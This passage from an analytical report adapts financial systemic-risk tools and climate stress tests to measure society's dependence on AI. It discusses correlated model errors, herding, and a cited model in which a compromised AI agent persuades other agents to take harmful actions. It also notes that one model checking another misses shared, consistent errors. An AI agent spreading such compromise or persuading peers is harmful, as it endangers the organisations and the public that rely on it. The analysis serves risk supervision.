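All these figures count users, systems or suppliers. None measures dependence, which is about what would happen if the AI stopped or went wrong. A law firm might draft every letter with AI and lose an hour a day without it. A water company might use AI only to balance pressure across its network, but the last engineers who could do that by hand have retired. The law firm would report far more use of AI in a survey, but the water company would be much more dependent on it.

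High adoption may therefore be harmless where substitution is easy. If staff still know the work, or the firm can switch to a rival model in an afternoon, losing one supplier is only a minor disruption. Cecchetti and colleagues doubt that switching will always be this easy. They also expect heavy users to lose interest in other sources of information, which would leave them with fewer substitutes. And a firm that could easily switch alone might struggle if all the supplier's other customers were switching on the same day.

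The British survey's closest measure of dependence is the share of AI systems that firms report as highly material, meaning roughly that they matter a great deal to the business. That share fell from 16% in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, but the number of highly material systems rose, so the total number of systems reported must have more than doubled. Firms had added many minor uses of AI as well as important ones.

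A highly material system may still be easy to replace. A bank's fraud detector, for example, could be vital but have an older version ready to take over. The totals are also skewed towards a few firms. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and almost half of firms had ten or fewer, but a firm with three systems might depend on AI more than one with three hundred.

Credit is much easier to measure than dependence on AI. A loan is a contract for a stated sum, so a central bank can add loans together and compare the total with national income. Lenders also monitor borrowers, because they lose money if a borrower defaults, but an organisation that lets its skills run down has no equivalent creditor watching it. The most direct way to measure an organisation's dependence is to take the AI away for a while and see what happens. Otherwise supervisors have to infer it from evidence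 such as how many people still train for the work and how long it takes to switch suppliers. Firms' own expectations are a weaker guide, but they suggest that dependence will grow. In the British survey, 40% of respondents rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### A boom that may have no bust

Borio argued that a credit boom causes the bust that follows it. Borrowers take on more debt than they can repay, lenders pull back and prices fall, and then repayments and defaults reduce the debt. The bust does great damage, but it limits how long the build-up can last. Past busts have also left a record that researchers have used to find warning signs.

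The delegation loop has no such limit. If the AI keeps working, an organisation can lose every relevant skill without having a crisis. Dependence isn't always bad. Rich societies have depended on electricity for a century, and few people want to change that. But AI, unlike electricity, can decide who gets a loan or a visa, and if people can no longer make such decisions themselves, they have lost influence as well as a skill.

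Even a serious failure might not reduce dependence. After a week's outage, most users would probably go straight back to the AI, because they would still have no other way to do the work. A fall in AI share prices could put a supplier out of business, but its customers would be no better at working without AI.

Trust in AI could collapse much faster than dependence on it. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people are quick to abandon algorithms that make mistakes, and compare the possible result in finance to a run. If a widely used model turned out to have been giving bad answers for months, organisations might want to stop using it immediately but need years to rebuild the skills to replace it.

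The lack of a bust also changes what a regulator should aim for. Borio distinguished a modest aim for macroprudential policy, making banks strong enough to survive the downturn, from the more ambitious one of slowing the boom. Spain made its banks set money aside in good years against future loan losses, which Borio thought had made them more resilient but had done little to slow the credit boom.

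For AI, the modest aim would mean keeping enough fallback capacity to get through an outage. A tax office could do that and still hand over more of its decisions to AI every year. Addressing gradual disempowerment would require the ambitious aim of slowing delegation where it reduces people's influence. Spain's experience suggests that requiring a buffer may not be enough to slow it.

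## What would the failure of one AI model do to everyone else?

If a widely used AI model failed, its users would suffer first, and the damage would then spread to the organisations that rely on them. Economists have built several measures of how distress spreads between banks. Measures that follow the links between firms could be adapted to AI if supervisors had the data, but those based on share prices have no direct counterpart for AI. None of these measures would detect a model that gave wrong answers without anyone noticing.

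### Following a failure through a network

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what happens when firms that owe each other money cannot all pay. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks* describes the rule in plain terms: a firm pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise shares out what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. In symbols,

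$$p_i = \min\left(\bar{p}_i,\; e_i + \sum_j \Pi_{ji}\,p_j\right)$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is what firm $i$ owes, $p_i$ what it actually pays, $e_i$ the money it has from outside the network, and $\Pi_{ji}$ firm $i$'s share of what firm $j$ owes.

Suppose firm A owes £10 million each to B and C but has only £12 million, so it pays each of them £6 million. B owes C £8 million and has £1 million of its own, so it can pay C only £7 million. It could have paid in full if A had. When debts run in a circle, what each firm can pay depends on what the others pay, so all the payments must be calculated together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

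This rule is hard to apply to AI because a supplier can't provide part of a service the way it can pay part of a debt. A supplier with half its computers running might serve half its customers normally and the rest not at all.

DebtRank is easier to adapt. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, designed it to follow distress that spreads before anyone defaults. Each firm has a distress level $h$ between 0 (healthy) and 1 (failed). The impact of one bank on another, $W$, is the loss that its failure would cause the other bank, divided by that bank's capital, up to a maximum of 1. The update rule, as written in *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015), is

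$$h_i(t) = \min\left[1,\; h_i(t-1) + \sum_{j\,\mid\,s_j(t-1)=D} W_{ji}\,h_j(t-1)\right]$$

The sum covers only firms in state $D$, those that became distressed in the previous step. Each firm passes on its distress once and then becomes inactive, so the same loss cannot go round a loop indefinitely.

For AI, $W$ could stand for the share of its work that an organisation would lose if another failed. Suppose a software company builds on an AI supplier's model, and a hospital uses both the model and the company's software. If the supplier failed, the software company would lose 0.5 of its work and the hospital 0.2. If the software company failed completely, the hospital would lose 0.4.

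| Distress | AI supplier | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In step 3 the software company passes on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which doubles the hospital's distress. A hospital manager who looked only at the contract with the AI supplier would miss half of that distress.

DebtRank then weights each firm by its share $v$ of the network's economic value and leaves out the initial distress:

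$$R = \sum_j h_j(T)\,v_j - \sum_j h_j(1)\,v_j$$

If the software company accounts for 0.3 of the network's value and the hospital for 0.5, the supplier's DebtRank is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. Its failure would affect 35% of the network's value, in addition to the supplier's own share.

Letting each firm pass on distress only once can understate the damage. If an ambulance service depended on the hospital, the hospital would pass on its first 0.2 of distress but not the 0.2 that arrived later. *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015) corrected this by letting firms pass on every new loss. For 183 listed European banks, the corrected method gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original method did.

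Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. The average score rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, and a firm's score was only weakly related to its size. Similarly, a small AI supplier could matter a great deal if important services had no substitute for it. *Identifying systemically important companies in the entire liability network* (2018) extends DebtRank beyond banks to the debts of companies across a whole country.

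The weights on the network's links are hard to estimate. Even in banking, Battiston and colleagues had no data on who had lent to whom, so they used shareholdings instead. Bardoscia and colleagues knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they generated 100 plausible networks that fitted the totals. For AI, somebody would also have to estimate how much work each user would lose, which would depend on how long the failure lasted. A hospital might manage well for an hour and badly for a month, but the steps in DebtRank do not represent a fixed length of time.

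### Measures based on share prices

Other measures infer the risk from markets instead of mapping the network. Value at risk is the loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, such as one week in a hundred. *CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2008) defines ΔCoVaR as the whole financial system's value at risk when one firm is in distress, minus the system's value at risk when that firm is in its normal state. If the system's one-in-a-hundred weekly loss is 5% when a bank is normal and 12% when it is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 7 percentage points. The bank may not have caused the extra loss, since something else could have hit everyone at once. Because current market prices make risk look low in a boom, as Borio warned, Adrian and Brunnermeier also made a forward-looking version that includes firms' debts and size.

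SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, gave the formula

$$\text{SRISK} = kD - (1-k)\,W\,(1-\text{LRMES})$$

where $D$ is the firm's debt, $W$ the market value of its shares, and LRMES the share of that value it would be expected to lose. They set $k$, the capital a firm needs as a fraction of its assets, at 8%. A firm with £90 billion of debt and shares worth £10 billion, which would lose 40% of their value, has an SRISK of 7.2 − 5.52 = £1.68 billion.

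Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns among the largest contributors to systemic risk in early 2005, more than three years before Lehman failed. But a Federal Reserve note (2020) criticised the measure because, in one snapshot, it assigned no systemic risk to JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, the two largest US banks.

| Measure | Data it needs | Closest data for AI |
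|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg and Noe | Every debt between firms, plus their outside assets and debts | None, because a lost service is not a debt |
| DebtRank | Loans between firms, their capital and their economic value | A register of who uses which model, with estimates of the work each user would lose |
| CoVaR | Years of weekly share prices for financial firms | None |
| SRISK | Share prices and each firm's debt | None |

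A tax office or public hospital has no share price. An AI supplier may have one, but it reflects the supplier's expected profits, which could rise as customers lose the ability to leave. Investors have also never seen a widely used model collapse, so they have no example from which to estimate how such failures would move prices together.

### Why a hundred users may offer little more protection than three

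Large numbers of users offer protection only if their errors are independent. Suppose $n$ users each make errors with variance $s$, and any two users' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error adds up $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ shared terms, each worth $rs$, and divides by $n^2$:

$$\frac{ns + n(n-1)rs}{n^2} = s\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With 100 independent users, $r$ is 0 and the variance falls to $0.01s$. With $r = 0.3$, it falls only to $0.307s$, about the same as for three independent users. A million users would reduce it to just over $0.3s$, because adding users shrinks only the part of the error they don't share.

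A faulty credit model that many banks used would therefore be a common exposure, even if each bank had spread its own lending carefully.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using different models should make errors less correlated, but recent experiments suggest that the benefit is often small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get a second opinion.

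Voting among models has the same weakness. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked pairs of models to judge the same claims, and also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, so the 0.3 in the example above is realistic. Choosing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims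 that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they shared a family.

These tests use questions with a right answer, and people may use AI in more varied ways for other tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. AI assistants seemed to make coding style more uniform, and many programmers adopted the same arbitrary number, 42, to start their random-number generators. But their approaches to the problems stayed diverse.

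Shared errors also matter when each decision affects a different person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) nevertheless questions whether using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and presents the loss of independent information as a stronger objection. Employers may also hire a similar number of people however they choose whom to interview.

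### A common shock and a threshold for contagion

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, take the argument from average errors to rare disasters. The two Federal Reserve economists model a large group of AI agents built on the same foundation model. Each agent causes some harm of its own, independently of the others, and occasionally a shock to the shared model hits all of them. Their main measure is expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases. As the group grows, expected shortfall for the average agent approaches

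$$\frac{M p}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

where $M$ is the size of the shock, $p$ its probability, $\mu$ the average independent harm, and $1-\tau$ the fraction of cases that count as the worst. The formula assumes that the average agent bears the full shock and that $p$ is no larger than $1-\tau$.

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, a shock of size 1 has a 3% probability and independent harm averages 0.15, so the expected harm is 0.18. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so average harm in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot reduce that average below 0.75, whereas without the shock it would fall towards 0.15. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real AI systems.

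Their second result concerns a fault or attack that spreads from one agent to another. They assume that agents are linked at random, with $c$ links each on average, and that a compromise crosses each link with probability $q$. The product $\beta = cq$ is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects early in an outbreak. Below 1, the outbreak stays small. Above 1, it can reach a large fraction $S$ of the agents, given by

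$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

If each agent has ten links and a compromise spreads across one link in five, each compromised agent compromises two others on average ($\beta = 2$), and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents. Splitting the agents into four equal, isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of all agents, but an attacker who struck all four groups at once could still reach 80%.

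Separating agents' computer systems may not be enough if the agents can still message each other, because a compromised agent could persuade others to take harmful actions. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, technical links contribute 0.8 to $\beta$ and persuasion contributes 0.4. Each is below the threshold, but their sum exceeds it if an agent persuaded to act can also spread the technical fault.

The random links are a serious simplification. In practice, many users depend on a few suppliers, so a fault at one supplier could reach many users directly, even if those users had no links to one another.

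### Faster runs and the evidence on herding

Financial agents can also harm each other by reacting to the same news. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who must decide whether to "run", by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience, $\theta$. Staying costs $c$ and pays $b$ if there is no crisis. Humans who try to run succeed with probability $p$, while AI investors always get out in time. If a fraction $\mu$ of investors are AI, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

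$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\left[(1-\mu)p + \mu\right]$$

Suppose $c/b$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.30. If half the investors are AI, the threshold rises to 0.40, because AI investors leave more reliably, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to leave early. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case but suffer a crisis in the second.

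Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to make crises more severe. Better information leaves fewer investors unsure what to do, so either almost nobody runs or almost everyone does. That prevents some needless selling when the system is sound, but means more investors join a run when it is weak. Shared data and similar models also make it easier for investors to run at the same time without coordinating. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. These predictions are theoretical, and the rise in the threshold comes entirely from the assumption that AI can exit more reliably than people.

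Early experiments are more reassuring. Nagaraj and Lee report that Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task previously given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models copied the crowd more when told to maximise profit, but still passed up most chances to profit by doing so. Nobody has yet tested whether models copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show that if they do, agents built on entirely different models could still cause losses together.

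The Bank of England is using scenario analysis and simulations to investigate this risk, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter published in April 2026. She said testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that she rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that this could change quickly.

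### Testing how firms react to one another

The Bank's current test of private markets is its second system-wide exploratory scenario. It ran the first in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The firms said what they would buy, sell and borrow during a ten-day market shock. The Bank combined their answers, worked out the effect on markets, and asked the firms to respond again.

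The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that banks would not make in a crisis, and that forced selling could make sterling corporate bonds very hard to trade. The market for British government bonds looked more resilient than in 2022, when pension funds' forced sales pushed it into crisis.

The current exercise is due to finish in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development, according to Claims Journal. The same October 2026 report described turmoil caused by AI as one of the options for the next exercise, but the Bank had not decided.

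A proposed test of AI dependence could use the same method. Supervisors would set out a scenario in which a major model is lost, ask every user what it would do, and add up the answers. They might find that most users planned to move to the same rival, which lacked the computers to serve them. The test would require hospitals, software companies and AI suppliers to take part as well as financial firms.

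### Harm without a failure

Every measure above starts from an event, such as a default, an outage or a rush to sell. A model that gave slightly wrong answers for months might cause no such event. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accepted about 13% of false claims when researchers read their written answers. A firm that used one model to check the other would see them agree each time and have no reason to look further.

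Contradictions can expose some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong, and a checker can detect this without knowing the answer. Depending on the test, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. In the DebtRank example, a hospital misled by one of these consistent errors would have a distress level of 0 until somebody noticed the harm to its patients.

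Influence can shift to an AI even when all its answers are right. Suppose a council's AI drafts good budgets and the members approve every one. The AI's distress level would also be 0, even if the members no longer understood the budget well enough to change it.

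## Can a stress test look decades ahead?

Central banks have run stress tests on one slow danger, climate change, and the Bank of England's test covered 30 years. Banks learned from it how little they knew about their exposure, but its loss estimates were rough, and most firms planned the same response to three very different scenarios. A test of AI dependence could borrow much of the design, but it would have no equivalent of the physics that lets climate scientists work out temperatures from emissions.

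### Thirty years in three scenarios

The Bank of England launched its climate exercise in June 2021. Seven banks and building societies took part, as did eleven insurers, counting the Lloyd's of London insurance market as one insurer. The Bank's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes three scenarios that run to 2050.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
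|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Tightens gradually from 2021 | Starts a decade later, and abruptly | Nothing new |
| Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Just under $900 | Over $1,000 | About $30, as in 2020 |
| Warming by 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Main economic harm | A temporary drag on growth | A short recession, with unemployment at 8.5% | Floods, storms and permanently lower growth |
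| Fall in value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The carbon price stands for all policies that make emissions more expensive, not only taxes. Even without new policies, scientists would not expect warming to reach 3.3°C until later in the century. The Bank took the damage expected between 2050 and 2080 and moved it earlier so that it would fall inside the test.

Firms estimated their losses on a fixed balance sheet, assuming they would keep the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020 for all 30 years. An oil company loan due in 2025 would stay on the books until 2050. This made the results easier to interpret and separated the size of the problem from the firms' promises to fix it. It probably overstated most losses, because a bank can stop lending to a declining industry within a few years. But it understated losses on consumer credit, where the riskiest borrowers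 defaulted early and no new ones took their place, so the remaining borrowers looked safer as the years passed.

In the Late Action scenario, the banks' loan losses more than doubled, which added about £110 billion over 30 years. The Bank thought the banks could bear this without a large effect on their capital. Its ordinary 2025 stress test produced similar loan losses in only five years. But about 40% of the added losses in the Late Action scenario, or £44 billion, fell in the first five years of the delayed transition. That is nearly £9 billion a year, compared with an average of less than £4 billion a year over the whole scenario.

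The end date also made unchecked warming look less harmful. Banks projected smaller losses with no action than with late action, which could suggest that doing nothing was safer. The losses were smaller partly because much of the damage from warming would come after 2050 and partly because the banks' models of floods and storms were weak. The Bank's staff estimated that filling some of the gaps in the models would raise the no-action losses to about the same level as those in the Late Action scenario.

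The banks' estimates also differed widely. When several banks had lent to the same company, the highest estimate of the loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest, partly because the banks disagreed about whether the company would carry out its plans to cut emissions.

### When everyone has the same plan

The Bank also asked firms how they would respond to each scenario. Most described the plans they already had for reaching net-zero emissions. Banks intended to reduce lending to much the same industries, such as oil and mining, whether or not governments acted on climate change.

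In February 2022 the Bank began a second round and told firms to assume that their competitors were taking similar actions. Banks then recognised that withdrawing credit from smaller borrowers might make those borrowers insolvent, since no other lender would step in. The Bank also asked what firms would do if their losses were twice as large as projected. Most said they would try to carry out the same plans faster.

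Putting banks and insurers in one exercise showed how much they relied on each other. Most banks assumed that insurance would pay for part of the damage from floods and storms. But insurers planned to raise prices or withdraw cover, which could leave about 7% of the households they insured without insurance.

The Bank set no pass mark, did not publish results for individual firms and did not use the exercise to set capital requirements, so a firm had little to lose by submitting its existing plan three times. The Bank reported that the exercise had spurred firms to improve how they manage climate risk, but it also found that they struggled to think through their responses in depth, partly because they had to guess what governments would do.

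### Missing data in Europe and America

The ECB's *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022) reported similar weaknesses in the euro area. Most banks lacked relevant data, and about 60% had no framework for testing climate risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test*. Only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans.

Mazars' *Results of the ECB 2022 climate risk stress test* reports that 41 of the 104 participating banks projected their own losses, and that the results led to no direct capital requirements. The loss projections covered only about a third of those 41 banks' exposures, so the totals are a poor guide to how much the banks could lose altogether. Like the Bank of England, the ECB found that losses were lower in an orderly transition than in a delayed one.

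In 2023 the Federal Reserve ran a smaller pilot with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo (Federal Reserve, 2024). It tested damage from weather separately from the costs of cutting emissions, and the results did not affect the banks' capital or supervision. The Fed's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights* lists gaps in the banks' data on insurance cover, borrowers' emissions and local protection such as flood defences. Most of the banks got data or models from outside vendors. Because there was little data to check the models against, the Fed let the banks use some models they had not fully validated.

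British firms also relied heavily on vendors, and their errors were mostly underestimates. Insurers that could adapt a vendor's model to fit the scenario typically projected much higher losses than those that could not. The Bank's staff calculated that annual insurance losses in Britain could rise by up to four times as much as the firms had projected. A hospital that asked its AI supplier how badly an outage would affect it might also get an estimate that was too low.

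### From emissions to a bank's losses

Many of these exercises used scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, explain how the network builds them:

1. The scenario writers choose a set of climate policies. In the Delayed Transition scenario, for example, countries keep to their existing policies until 2030 and then tighten them sharply.
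2. Three models of the energy system and the economy work out which fuels and technologies people would use, the resulting emissions, and the carbon price needed to meet the policy's targets.
3. A climate model converts the emissions into a global temperature.
4. A damage function, which is an equation estimated from past weather and growth, converts changes in the climate into lost output.
5. A model of the world economy combines the damage with the costs of the transition and projects figures such as output and interest rates.

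Each bank then estimates what this would do to its borrowers. Suppose a steelmaker emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and earns $40 million before paying for them. At $30 a tonne it pays $6 million. At $300, roughly the price that the NGFS (2024) thinks a transition to net zero would need by 2035, it pays $60 million and loses money unless it raises its prices or cuts its emissions. The bank's expected loss on a loan is

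$$\text{expected loss} = \text{amount lent} \times \text{probability of default} \times \text{share lost in a default}$$

If the steelmaker owes the bank $50 million and the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default, an increase in the probability of default from 2% to 10% raises the bank's expected loss from $0.4 million to $2 million.

Two of the three energy models assume perfect foresight, so companies in them prepare for policies that real companies might not expect. To account for some of this surprise, the network adds a shock to business confidence in 2031 and 2032 in its two most disorderly scenarios. The models' oil prices have also drawn criticism. In Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, Mike Coffin, the think tank's head of oil and gas, called it "very surprising" that prices rose in every scenario, since he would expect them to fall when the world uses much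 less oil. A bank that relied on those prices could underestimate its losses on loans to oil producers.

### The dispute over damage

Critics have long complained that damage functions understate the harm from warming. Altiorem's report summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, says that in some models, 3°C of warming costs only 2% of global output. Many models use a quadratic function, in which doubling the warming quadruples the damage. If 3°C costs 2%, 6°C would cost only 8%, although warming on that scale could set off changes with no precedent in the data. The NGFS acknowledged that its earlier damage function was more likely to underestimate losses than overestimate them. Its scenarios still leave out tipping points and migration.

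In November 2024 the network adopted a new function from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* that April. Its estimates of lost output in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario.

Most of the increase came from an assumption about how long the economy takes to recover from a bad year. Suppose warming takes 0.2% off output every year for 25 years. If the economy recovers from each loss by the following year, output at the end is only 0.2% lower than it would have been. If it never recovers, the losses accumulate to almost 5%. The new function let the effects of a climate shock last for up to ten years. Economists have not settled which assumption is right.

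Two critiques followed in August 2025. One showed that the study's estimates for 2100, about three times larger than earlier ones, depended heavily on faulty data for a single country, Uzbekistan. In the other, the statistician Christof Schötz argued that the study greatly understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as too independent of each other. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, and their institute said they would submit a new version.

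According to Retraction Watch (2025), the corrected estimate of lost income after 26 years is 17%, down from 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Altiorem gives the range as 6% to 31%. Schötz says the correction still ignores many strong correlations between regions. The retraction doesn't show that the older, lower estimates were right, because they left out the same tipping points. When central banks around the world build their scenarios on a single study, as they did here, they can all be exposed to its errors.

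The British and European tests had used an earlier set of scenarios, so the retraction did not affect them. The NGFS (2025) promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific committee to advise on them. The new scenarios had not appeared on the network's list of publications by late October.

Climate exercises have since lost support in the United States. The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, saying the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. Elsewhere the network is still growing. It had 150 central banks by September 2026 (De Meulemeester, 2026, *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats*), and it is recruiting scientists to help it model risks such as species loss. That month it also published an updated guide for supervisors, which includes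 capital buffers for climate risk among its suggestions (De Meulemeester, 2026, *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*).

### A ten-year test of AI dependence

Assuming a fixed balance sheet would defeat the purpose of a long test of AI dependence, because supervisors would want to study how dependence grows. If an office's use of AI were held at today's level, the test would only show how the office would handle an outage today. Letting participants adjust as they like is no better, since each could assume that it would fix its weaknesses in time. In 2022 the ECB used a fixed balance sheet for its short-term scenario and an adjusting one for the long term, according to Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*. Supervisors of AI could prescribe how quickly adoption grows and how much fallback capacity remains, and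 then separately ask participants how they would respond.

Suppose a tax office, a hospital and a bank all use the same AI supplier and have equal amounts of essential work. In every path, AI does 20% of that work in year 1, 60% in year 5 and 90% in year 10.

- **Fallback kept:** the three users go on training staff and regularly practise working without AI.
- **Fallback lost:** they stop training and let the old procedures lapse, but the AI keeps working.
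- **Access lost:** they let their fallback lapse in the same way, and in year 10 the supplier's service disappears for a month.

Each user reports how much of its normal work it could do during a month without its supplier. In the last column, it reports how much it actually managed. The three users plan to send work to a rival supplier in an emergency, and that supplier also reports how much of this work it could accept.

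| | Year 1, all paths | Year 5, fallback kept | Year 5, fallback lost | Year 10, fallback kept | Year 10, fallback lost | Year 10, access lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 95% | 85% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Hospital | 95% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Bank | 95% | 85% | 75% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Rival supplier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |

By year 10 without fallback, the tax office's own staff can do only 20% of its work. The office reports that it could do 50% because it plans to send another 30% to the rival supplier. The hospital and the bank each plan to send 30% of their work there too, but the rival has room for only a third of what the three plan to send. When the service disappears, each user can move only 10% of its work, so the tax office can get only 30% of its work done.

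Supervisors who added up the plans would see this problem before any outage, and could ask the users to plan again knowing how little spare capacity the rival had. The hospital might decide to keep more trained staff, or it might ask the rival for guaranteed priority, which would leave the tax office and the bank worse off.

Averages would be as misleading here as in the climate test. The tax office loses 70% of one month's work, but that is less than 0.6% of its work over the decade. Comparing costs could also mislead. Users save money by giving up their fallback, and a test that stopped in year 9 would make that look like the better choice. Supervisors could borrow the Bank's method of bringing later damage forward to an earlier year, and test in year 10 the level of dependence they fear in year 20.

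### What climate testers have that AI testers lack

Climate stress testers can calculate a likely range of temperatures from a path of emissions, and all participants can use the same units, tonnes and degrees. Dependence on AI has no agreed unit, and the capabilities of the best models are a poor substitute because a model can improve a lot without people relying on it more. Climate economists still disagree about damage functions after decades of work, which suggests that estimating the harm to society would be the hardest step in an AI stress test.

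AI has also progressed faster than most forecasts predicted, so a ten-year path for adoption could be out of date within a year or two. Parts of a climate scenario can date quickly too. The Bank of England's Early Action scenario had a carbon price of $70 a tonne at the end of 2021, when permits in the European Union's carbon market already cost about $102, though the two prices are not directly comparable. But an unexpected carbon price in one year hardly changes how warm the world will be in 2050, whereas one new AI model could change which jobs people hand over to AI.

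Climate modellers have a partial answer to uncertain timing. Ju and colleagues explain that the network's online tool for projecting climate impacts assumes that most impacts depend on how much the world has warmed, not when it got there. An estimate of the harm at 2°C is therefore still useful if the world reaches 2°C ten years early. Supervisors could likewise ask, without giving a date, what would happen once AI did 90% of a tax office's assessments. They would also have to specify how long AI had been doing this work, since the office would lose more of its experienced caseworkers each year.

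## How long could an essential service run without its AI?

How long an essential service could run without its AI depends on how fast undone work piles up and how much delay the public can bear. British financial regulators already make firms answer a similar question. For each important service, a firm must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption it judges its customers and the financial system can bear, and then test whether it could stay within that limit. The same method would work fairly well for an AI system that disappeared overnight, but much less well for one that stayed online and made bad decisions.

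### The British rules, step by step

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers, published the rules in March 2021. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances. Banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and the larger investment firms all have to follow them. A firm has to do six things:

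1. Name its important services. These are services to outside customers whose failure could cause intolerable harm to those customers or threaten the financial system. Cash withdrawals would normally count, but the bank's own payroll would not.
2. Map what each service relies on, including people, procedures, buildings, data, technology and outside suppliers. An AI model belongs on this map, provided the firm knows it is there.
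3. Set an impact tolerance for each service. It must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected.
4. Assume that the disruption has already happened. Managers cannot excuse a weakness by arguing that the event is unlikely.
5. Test the service against severe but plausible scenarios, such as corrupted data, the loss of key staff or the failure of a supplier.
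6. Fix whatever would push the service past its tolerance, and record the results in a self-assessment that the board approves.

The fourth step, like a bank stress test, lets firms avoid estimating probabilities. The tolerance plays the same role as the hurdle rate, except that each firm chooses its own tolerances, while supervisors choose a bank's hurdle rate. Regulators can challenge a tolerance that looks too generous, but they need to know the service well to do so.

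### A benefits agency loses its AI

The rules cover only financial firms, but an invented benefits agency shows how the same steps could work elsewhere. The agency receives 10,000 claims a day and decides them by AI. It judges that the public could bear a backlog of 40,000 claims. If the AI stops, 50 trained staff can each decide 40 claims a day by hand, or 2,000 in total, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day. The time until it reaches the tolerance is

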